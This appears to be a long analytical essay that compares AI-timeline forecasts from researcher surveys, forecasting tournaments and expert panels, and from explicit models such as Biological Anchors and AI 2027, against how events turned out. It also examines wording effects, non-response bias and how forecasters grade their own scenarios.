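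The wording effects don't explain the change, since they were present in every round. A change in who replied could explain some of the first shift, because AI Impacts went from surveying authors at two venues to surveying authors at six. In 2016, respondents who had studied in China expected HLMI in 28 years and those who had studied in the United States expected it in 76, so a different regional mix of authors could move the combined date by years. Comparing only NeurIPS and ICML authors would remove most of this problem. The second shift is harder to attribute to the venues, because both rounds used six.

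The latest two rounds are more consistent with researchers learning from news about AI. The dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation both moved earlier in both rounds, and different people gave the two dates, so chance is an unlikely cause. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the HLMI date hardly changed while the full automation date moved 26 years later. It is hard to think of any news about AI that would justify both results.

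The survey by Zhang and colleagues allows a more direct check, because they went back to the 352 people who had answered in 2016. They could match 49 of them with their earlier answers to the same form of the question. Over about three years, this group's forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The shift can't be due to a different mix of people, but the group was so small that the change was not statistically significant.

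Zhang and colleagues' 289 new respondents gave 2060, close to the 2058 from the reanalysed 2016 answers, which the researchers take as a sign that expert opinion was stable. But the new respondents were asked about an easier target, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This should have led to an earlier date, so either respondents were more pessimistic than the 2016 group, as the 49 seemed to have become, or they paid little attention to the definition. Because of such rewording, AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own.

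Even if researchers responded to news after 2022, their new dates aren't necessarily closer to the truth. Someone who takes full account of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. A long run of moves towards earlier dates would therefore suggest that researchers keep underreacting. Two moves are too few to show this, since they would be in the same direction half the time by chance.

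### Milestones that have come due

Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) can't yet be scored in any useful way. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, so they get a Brier score of 0.01 on that question, but a forecaster who had said 1% or 20% would also have scored well. Forecasts of the surveys' narrower milestones are more informative. The 2016 survey included 32 of these milestones, each given to a random subset of at least 24 respondents.

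The table lists a few examples from the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds. The last column is a rough judgement, because respondents estimated when a milestone would be *feasible*, and people can disagree about whether an untried one is feasible.

| Milestone | Round | Expected by | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate languages | 2016 | 2024 | Largely reached, though arguable for rare languages |
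| Write a high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Reached by about 2023 |
| Write simple Python code | 2022 | About 2027 | Reached by 2024 at the latest |
| Download and fine-tune a language model unaided | 2023 | 2028 | Very probably reached |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | Claimed, under review |
| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Possibly claimed, unconfirmed |

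The Python forecast reflects worst on the surveys. In 2023 respondents brought it forward to 2025, although AI systems could arguably already do the task when they answered. Respondents misjudged the current state of the field as much as its future.

VentureBeat reported that the 2023 respondents expected the mathematics milestones to take 22 and 27 years. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with machine-checked proofs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. A claim OpenAI made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium problems, was based on work by the same model. OpenAI says that results without a formal proof could contain errors. If even a few of the results meet the standard of a top journal, the 22-year forecast was about two decades too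 long.

A table of milestones already reached can't show that AI researchers are always too cautious, because it leaves out everything that is running late. Suppose a 2016 survey gave each of six milestones a 50% chance of being reached by 2026, and they actually arrive in 2019, 2021, 2023, 2029, 2033 and 2040. Half arrive before 2026, as they should if the forecasts were good. Someone checking in 2026 would count only the first three and report that they came five years early on average. By 2040, when all six have arrived, the average is a year and a half late.

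Scoring only the milestones whose expected date has passed creates the opposite bias, because it includes those that are late but leaves out any that researchers expected in 2045 and that arrived in 2026. A fair score has to cover every milestone on the list at a date fixed in advance, use the probability that respondents gave for that date, and count milestones not yet reached as zeros. The 2016 list can now be scored this way, since its ten-year forecasts ran to mid-2026. Respondents gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being feasible within those ten years. If they were well calibrated, at least about ten of the 32 should have been feasible by then.

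Comparing forecasts across successive surveys avoids looking only at milestones that have already been reached, but it measures changes of opinion rather than errors. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2049, the 2019 respondents by 2034, and the 2023 respondents before 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. The 2016 figure is uncertain, since Zhang and colleagues give it as 2059, probably because they combined the answers differently.

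Even if researchers predicted milestones accurately, that would be weak evidence for their predicted dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Epoch AI scored predictions about AI progress in 2025 from a survey that was not limited to AI researchers. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Both groups could see where benchmarks were heading over the next year, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and the scores don't show which group is right about that.

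### Who replies, and what they know

Surveys have a clear advantage over the published predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied because they reach people who would never have announced a date. But most people invited don't reply. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. In a 2019 survey, respondents had somewhat fewer influential publications than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. Neither comparison can show whether people who expect early dates are more likely to reply.

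The shortage of respondents from leading AI companies may matter more. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers at such companies and at universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth. If company researchers also expect HLMI sooner, a survey with too few of them will report later dates than the field as a whole expects. Twenty-five interviews are too few to estimate the size of this bias, and company researchers could be the ones who are wrong, since they have money and reputations invested in rapid progress.

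Even in a perfectly representative sample, researchers who know how to build AI may not know when others will build it. Grace and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They reply that progress in many technologies has been regular enough for experts to use in forecasting, and that the average of many people's answers is usually more accurate than the answer of one person picked at random. Both points are sound, but regular progress is a reason to extrapolate the trend directly, and averaging can't remove an error that most respondents share. There was also no sign in their data that more expertise changes the answer, as neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a respondent expected HLMI.

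Some defenders of surveys say only that they aim to record what a field believes. The researchers who ran the 2023 survey wrote that expert predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth but can be "one important piece of the puzzle". On this view, the 2042 date records what AI researchers believed in December 2024, and that record remains accurate even if HLMI arrives in 2030 or never. Governments have good reason to want to know what researchers believe, because they can then tell whether concern about near-term AI is confined to a few companies.

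The wording effects also weaken this defence. If researchers had a settled belief about when machines will outperform people, their answers should not move by decades when the question mentions occupations instead of tasks. Many respondents probably work out a date on the spot, and the question influences what they think of. The surveys are more convincing where wording makes little difference, such as on the direction in which opinion has moved since 2022. To produce a date that someone could plan around, forecasters need a reason to think harder about the question. One way to give them a reason is to score their forecasts, as the Forecasting Research Institute plans to do with its expert panel.

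## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI questions

Since 2021, researchers have used tournaments and panels to put the same AI questions to specialists, superforecasters and sometimes the general public, and some of those questions have now resolved. The results are the closest available to a direct comparison of forecasting methods on AI questions, although the researchers mostly compared groups of people rather than methods.

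### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered questions about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*, reverses these numbers, probably by mistake, since Hadshar elsewhere reports that 88 superforecasters answered a single question.

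The institute wanted the superforecasters and the experts to learn from each other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people of their own type. Later, each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts to debate the questions again and revise their forecasts. The institute also gave prizes for good written explanations.

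For questions about years after 2030, the institute couldn't wait for the outcomes, so it used reciprocal scoring. Each participant predicted what other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and the closest predictions earned the highest scores. Superforecasters did better, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. The method rewards people for knowing what others think, so if everyone shared a mistake, they could all get excellent scores.

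The two groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else. The table compares superforecasters with the participants who specialised in AI. For the "advanced AI" question, a single system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a classic Atari game. The other question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

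| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |

Only nine AI experts answered the first question and five the second, so one or two different experts could have changed these medians considerably.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The spread of forecast dates for advanced AI narrowed by 38% among superforecasters during the tournament and widened by 35% among AI experts. People who discuss a question together can converge on a wrong answer, so the superforecasters' growing agreement isn't evidence that their forecasts became more accurate.

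Like the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, superforecasters gave inconsistent answers. In a questionnaire after the tournament, they gave a median probability of 3.75% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only 3% that it would do so before 2100, even though any year before 2070 is also before 2100.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results that AI systems achieved. Three are results on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

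| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts forecast all four results better than superforecasters did, but both groups expected much slower progress. If the percentages are the chances they gave to a result at least this good, unbiased forecasters would average about 50% over many questions. By that standard, experts were about 25 percentage points too low and superforecasters about 40. Using the experts' forecasts instead of the superforecasters' would therefore have removed only about 15 points of the 40-point underestimate. The four results aren't independent, though, because better language models raised all of these scores.

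Some forecasters had already underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark before the tournament, and people did so again in 2022. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. According to Sarma and colleagues, both specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH at first, and the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low in the second year.

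The experts' advantage disappeared across all 38 questions combined. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups beat a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The institute also tested two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either formula. The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, several times the difference between the groups. The median may have been slightly better than the no-change formula, but there was no sign that it beat the trend formula.

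A forecaster can learn more about method from these comparisons of procedures than from the contest between experts and superforecasters. On these questions, averaging many people's forecasts worked much better than relying on one person's, and a formula that needed no experts did about as well as the average. But the institute points out that the formulas benefited from the choice of questions, since many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The overall result therefore doesn't show that extending a trend would have predicted the jump in AI scores.

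The participants made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

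Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their fields than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts' better forecasts may therefore reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect a lot from their own field. Separating this tendency from real knowledge would require questions on which AI progress turned out slower than expected.

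Tournament participants forecast the cost of computing in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The median forecast was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Hadshar notes that Epoch AI later put the cost of the largest reasonable training run in 2023 at $60 million. If that estimate is right, spending had passed the superforecasters' median a year before the forecast's end date. One team had written that costs seemed to be "stuck in the $10M figure", and another that they had flattened out.

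### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Two years later, a different group forecast benchmark results much more accurately. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and 73% said they had worked on or studied AI. The respondents expected fast progress, and half predicted high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

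Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. In the table, OSWorld tests whether AI systems can carry out simple tasks on a computer, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the starting values include o3's results on the benchmarks where it changed the best known score.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
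|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

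The median forecast was more accurate than an assumption of no change on all five benchmarks, but by widely varying margins. On FrontierMath it was off by less than one point, compared with nearly 17 for no change. On SWE-bench Verified, where respondents overestimated progress, it was off by seven points, compared with nine for no change. For public concern about technology, however, assuming no change would have been much more accurate than the forecast.

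Pimpale and colleagues used fitted curves to forecast three of the same benchmarks, for a date only a month later. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench came within four points of the survey's medians, so both methods were too high on the first and too low on the second. The two methods may have agreed because respondents were extending the same trends in their heads.

On RE-Bench, the survey's median forecast of 1.1 was closer to the result, 1.13, than the curves' forecast of 0.73. This was despite the survey's respondents having slightly older information, since Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast in February, after the survey had closed. Respondents who gave high forecasts thought that companies would train heavily for this kind of task and that reasoning models would suit it. The fitted curves left out such considerations, and informed judgement seems to have captured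 something they missed. The comparison is rough, because the result came from only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

Before OpenAI announced o3, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual score. After the announcement, it was about 10% above. Different people answered before and after, so the news may not explain the whole change. Still, a comparison of two methods needs to use the same cut-off date for both, because a few weeks of new information can affect accuracy more than the choice of method.

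Respondents did less well on questions about the world outside benchmarks. They gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models:

- 60% for cybersecurity
- 65% for model autonomy
- 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

OpenAI raised all three, so the medians had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category.

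Respondents made their largest error on revenue. Many seem to have assumed that it would double or triple, roughly as it had before, but it grew about 4.8-fold from an updated starting figure of $6.4 billion. Good forecasters also underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

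Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On each of the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the result, but only 58% did on revenue. More than a hundred people gave a range for each question, but these percentages are only weak evidence about calibration because all the ranges for a question were tested against the same outcome.

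The forecasters' written explanations give a few clues about method. Some people whose Cybench forecasts were too low had argued that the tasks looked hard instead of extending the benchmark's trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract attention to cyberattacks. But only a few dozen people explained their forecasts, so Epoch AI could not compare the accuracy of everyone who used a trend with that of everyone who didn't.

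### Metaculus on AI questions

Metaculus has been well calibrated overall, but that record combines AI with many other subjects. Its forecasts could be well calibrated on elections and economic statistics and still consistently put AI developments too early or too late.

The number of people who answer Metaculus' AI questions also varies greatly. In its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which used the AI Digest questions, three people had forecast RE-Bench and five had forecast FrontierMath by February 2025. The combined forecast for RE-Bench was 1.01, not far below the final value of 1.13. That is a decent result for three people, but it is almost no evidence of how accurate a large crowd would be, and having a large crowd is what makes Metaculus different from a small panel.

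Metaculus and the XPT superforecasters can be compared on dates for AGI as of 31 October 2022, when the tournament closed. On that day, Metaculus gave 2028 for a weaker definition of AGI and 2040 for a stronger one. Hadshar places the tournament's "advanced AI" between the two in difficulty, so a Metaculus date for it would probably have fallen between 2028 and 2040, at least two decades before the superforecasters' median of 2060. Both groups gave probabilities on carefully worded questions and could see other people's arguments, but calling both "crowd forecasting" would hide this disagreement. Metaculus's date for the stronger definition has since moved to about 2033.

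### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in November 2025 with 339 experts, who answer new questions roughly once a month. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports second-round answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. This expert group is much larger than the five or nine AI experts behind some of the XPT medians, but only some of its members work on AI itself.

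Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, separate two reasons why the experts' combined forecasts cover such a wide range. One is that each expert is unsure, and the other is that the experts disagree. If expert *i* gives a distribution with mean *m*<sub>i</sub> and variance *s*<sub>i</sub>², the variance of the combined distribution is

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\text{average of } s_i^2}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } m_i}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

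Across all the questions, uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for roughly half of the variation. So even among people the institute classes as experts, a forecast depends a great deal on who gives it. The group's median can look stable from one round to the next even when its members hold very different views.

A forecast about METR's time horizons offers an early check on the panel. An 80% time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes four times out of five. In spring 2026, the panel predicted the longest one METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR's longest measurement was already 3 hours 6 minutes.

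The year isn't over, but it is fairly clear that the forecasts are too low. Unless METR revises its figure downwards, the public's median is already too low. The experts' median would be right only if the best time horizon grew by about 10% in the almost eight months after 8 May. If it instead doubled every seven months, it would reach nearly seven hours by the end of December. The three medians are half an hour apart, but all of them could be too low by several hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* itself concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

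Superforecasters were more sceptical than experts about AI in the 2022 tournament, but they aren't always. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports the panel's predictions of when AI systems will forecast better than superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. *The Copier Line* cites the institute's view that ForecastBench results are more consistent with parity than with clear AI outperformance, so AI systems may already be close to that point. Moving the superforecasters' dates earlier because of their mistakes in 2022 might therefore correct for a bias they no longer have.

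The wording of one of the panel's survey questions has also caused trouble. The institute described three scenarios for AI progress and asked participants to predict what the panel would later decide had happened, so that it could score the answers. Someone who answers 30% for rapid progress may mean that rapid progress has a 30% chance, or that 30% of the panel will eventually say it occurred. titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that many respondents probably misread the question, which was long and complicated. The institute changed how its report described the results but said that the problem didn't affect its main findings. titotal recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario and using other questions for scoring.

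### Comparing people and comparing procedures

In the XPT, experts and superforecasters went through the same stages under the same rules. If one group did better, the likely cause was something about its members, such as their knowledge or caution. Such a result helps someone decide whom to ask, but it is little help in deciding whether to extend a trend, build a model or look for past cases, because each participant was free to do any of these.

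The teams' written explanations show differences in method that the group labels hide. On one question, participants forecast how much the efficiency of training image-recognition systems would improve by 2024 and 2030. In the explanations Hadshar collects, one team reported that most of its members had extended the existing trend. Another calculated the trend explicitly, converting a 44-fold improvement over seven years into an 8.7-fold improvement over the next four. Other participants expected the rate of improvement to fall, and some assumed that nobody would work on the problem any more.

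The trend alone implied an improvement of about 70% a year. The ranges in the superforecasters' forecasts implied between about 23% and 58%, so as a group they discounted the trend. A median combines forecasts from people who extended the trend with forecasts from people who rejected it, so scoring the median can't show which method was better, but scoring the recorded calculations separately could.

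In one case, two forecasting methods drew on the same people's views. In the questionnaire after the tournament, participants directly estimated the chance of transformative AI by 2070. Hadshar also put the tournament's forecasts of training costs and algorithmic progress into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates when AI developers will be able to train transformative AI.

| Chance of transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
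|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3.75% | 16% |
| Model using the group's forecasts | 53% | 65% |

Switching between the groups changes the answer by about 12 percentage points with either procedure, while switching from the direct question to the model changes it by about 49 points in both groups.

The two forecasts had different targets, so the procedure does not explain all of the 49-point difference. The direct question defined transformative AI as AI that came with economic growth of more than 15% in a year. The model is about an AI system reaching human-level performance on a transformative task, which could happen without such growth. The model also kept most of Epoch AI's assumptions, which participants might have rejected if asked. Still, a table that labels its forecasts only "superforecasters" could give readers either 4% or 53%.

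## AI timeline models and scenarios checked against events

An explicit model derives its date for advanced AI from several smaller forecasts, such as how much companies will spend on training or how fast algorithms will improve. Researchers can check many of these years before the predicted date. Each model is still one forecast by one team, and a few cases are not enough to judge how accurate models are in general, but checking them can reveal which parts fail and how much a failure changes the predicted date.

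### Biological Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computing the training would take with 2020 algorithms, using several methods. One counted the operations a human brain performs while growing up. Assuming about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for 30 years, or about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, the total is 10<sup>24</sup>. Her highest estimate, about 10<sup>41</sup>, covered all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. Others used the size of the genome or of a neural network comparable to the brain. Cotra weighted the estimates by judgement and then projected when a developer could pay for that much computing.

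The projection is easiest to follow in factors of ten. Let *G* be the number of factors of ten between the computing required and what was affordable in 2020. If cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms close *h*, *s* and *a* factors of ten a year, the wait is

$$t = \frac{G}{h+s+a}$$

Cotra assumed that computing per dollar would double about every two and a half years (*h* = 0.12) and that spending, after an early jump, would double every two years until it reached a ceiling (*s* = 0.15). She put algorithmic progress at roughly 30% a year (*a* = 0.11). Without the jump and the ceiling, a gap of ten orders of magnitude would take 26 years to close, which gives 2046. Her median was around 2050.

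Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, later compared these inputs with events. His verdict, quoted by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, was that Cotra came close on spending and on computing per dollar, and so more or less foresaw the data-centre boom. But algorithms improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% she had assumed. Her figure came mainly from a study of how much less computing it took over time to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Alexander explains that progress on such an easy task had already slowed, while progress at the frontier had not.

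The trend in that study was about 70% a year, which Cotra rounded down. The table shows how each rate changes the wait in the simplified calculation.

| Algorithmic progress | Factors of ten gained per year | Years to close a gap of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year (Cotra) | 0.38 | 26 |
| 70% a year (the AlexNet trend) | 0.50 | 20 |
| 200% a year (Alexander) | 0.75 | 13 |

If Alexander's figure is right, this input alone doubles the wait. Extending the AlexNet trend without adjusting it would have removed nearly half the error. Cotra had said she was least certain about this input.

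The weights Cotra assigned by judgment matter even more. At her rates, each tenfold increase in the computing required adds 2.6 years, so the estimates based on a human upbringing and on the whole of evolution, which differ by 17 factors of ten, give dates 44 years apart. No measurement taken since 2020 shows which estimate is right. In 2022 Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040. Continued progress in deep learning was one reason, but part of the change came from a lower bar for "transformative" and more weight on estimates that required less computing.

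The blogger nostalgebraist had objected that this seemingly complicated model could depend on just one or two parameters. He thought the crucial one was Moore's law. Alexander says he was wrong about that but right about the general point. Alexander concludes that the error threw off the estimate entirely, but in doing so he assumes that AI will arrive well before 2050. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, which predicts that it will.

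### The curve behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding and then develops superintelligence during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the story's pace was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. By the time they published it, none of the authors had 2027 as their median.

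Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic supported the date with a simulation of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the coding work of AI researchers about 30 times as fast as they can and at a fraction of the cost. The simpler of their two methods extended the trend in METR's time horizon, starting from 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Jurkovic judged that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of a month and a half, while Lifland judged that it would need ten years. The simulation calculated when the trend would reach the required length, added some months for the AI to become cheap enough, and then shortened the wait to account for AI speeding up AI research.

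They put about 40% of the probability on a constant doubling time of 4.5 months. About as much went to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T*₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction *α*, then *n* doublings take

$$T_0\left[1+(1-\alpha)+\dots+(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right] = \frac{T_0}{\alpha}\left[1-(1-\alpha)^n\right]$$

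The total never exceeds *T*₀/*α*, however large *n* is. Here that limit is 45 months, at which point the time horizon becomes infinite. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) worked this out from the published code and argued that the result depended mainly on the shape of the curve. The table applies both curves to the two thresholds, counting a working year as 2,000 hours and leaving out the later adjustments.

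| Start and threshold | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

The two forecasters' disagreement about the threshold shifts the forecast date by more than two years with a constant doubling time, and by eight months on the superexponential curve. The last row is from a Reddit user's experiment, which started the full simulation at 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

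Lifland and Jurkovic argued that going from week-long to year-long tasks takes fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long ones. titotal doubted this because AI systems learn from examples, and long projects provide fewer of them. Even if later doublings of task length are easier, it doesn't follow that each takes exactly 10% less time than the one before.

The data also didn't show which curve was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and both fit about equally well. But by 2030 one predicts an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

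### The assumed acceleration

The simulation also assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research. At first, each simulated day brought about 1.1 days' worth of progress, and this multiplier rose as AI improved. The adjustment applied to every curve, so even the one labelled "exponential" was superexponential.

To test the assumption, titotal ran the calculation backwards. It implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI, whereas Jurkovic, one of the simulation's makers, estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster. Removing the assumed acceleration from the forecasters' preferred method made Lifland's median date about four years later.

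That preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", began with the date when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, the research-engineering benchmark. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation didn't use it. Lifland and Jurkovic entered their own dates instead, and Jurkovic's most likely date, in 2025, fell outside the fitted curve's 80% range. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, then found that a table listed the dates and apologised, but maintained that readers would get the wrong impression.

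Lifland replied the same day for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted several criticisms and awarded titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. One mistake was that the team had widely shared a graph as the forecast, although the simulation had not produced it. Lifland defended using judgement where data were missing and said titotal's alternative curve seemed less plausible to him than his own. An updated version of the model still gave a 25 to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He put the chance at over 10% if there was no superexponential growth apart from AI's effect on research.

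Lifland has a point about missing data, because leaving AI's effect on research out of a model amounts to assuming that the effect is zero. But that is a reason to use a wide range of curves and dates, not to give 40% of the probability to one formula.

The AI Futures Project published a replacement model on 31 December 2025. It tied the time horizon to "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a slowdown in data-centre construction would push the forecast dates later. In August 2026 the group conceded that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the time-horizon curve. The group now gives most weight to coding speed-up, where the shape of the curve matters less.

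### How the authors graded their scenario

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's first nine months with events. They concluded that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A simple pace ratio divides the change that happened by the change predicted for the same period:

$$r = \frac{\text{actual value} - \text{starting value}}{\text{predicted value} - \text{starting value}}$$

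For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, for a ratio of 0.19. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on how the ratios are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged first within categories such as compute and revenue, then across categories, which gave 58 to 66%. Without the categories, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and they considered capabilities more informative. That choice is reasonable, and it gave a result less favorable to their own scenario.

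A pace ratio becomes a forecast if one assumes that the rest of the story will run at the same speed. The AI Futures Project starts the clock at 2025.25 and puts automated coding at the beginning of 2027:

$$\text{arrival} = 2025.25 + \frac{2027 - 2025.25}{r}$$

At 75% of the scenario's pace, coding would be automated in mid-2027. The choice of averaging method alone can move that date by 11 months, from May 2027 at 84% of the pace to April 2028 at 58%. The scenario also expects progress to speed up sharply as AI takes over research, and a steady pace on revenue or compute can't show whether that will happen.

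Later grades were higher than the earlier 65%. In a note added in July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at "more like 75%", and the August update gave 70 to 90%. Part of the increase is real. One of the authors, replying on the blog Second Thoughts, said that OpenAI's valuation had gone from 44% of the predicted pace to about on trend. But for the August figure the group also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 compute predictions, most of which had been on pace. Replacing old predictions makes sense for measuring current speed, but it means the 65% and 70–90% figures are based on different sets of predictions.

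The grade for time horizons shows how much forecasters who grade themselves can affect the result by choosing the baseline, even in good faith. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the team had shown the public. The first comparison is a better test of the model, but an outside grader would probably have chosen the second, which better tests what readers were told to expect.

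Measuring from a revised starting point also makes the ratio a misleading measure of how fast AI was progressing. The effect of AI on software research was well behind the scenario, largely because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of that effect for early 2025. The group notes in a comment that there had been significant progress during 2025 and that the grade is arguably too harsh. The grade does still show that AI had got less far than the scenario predicted.

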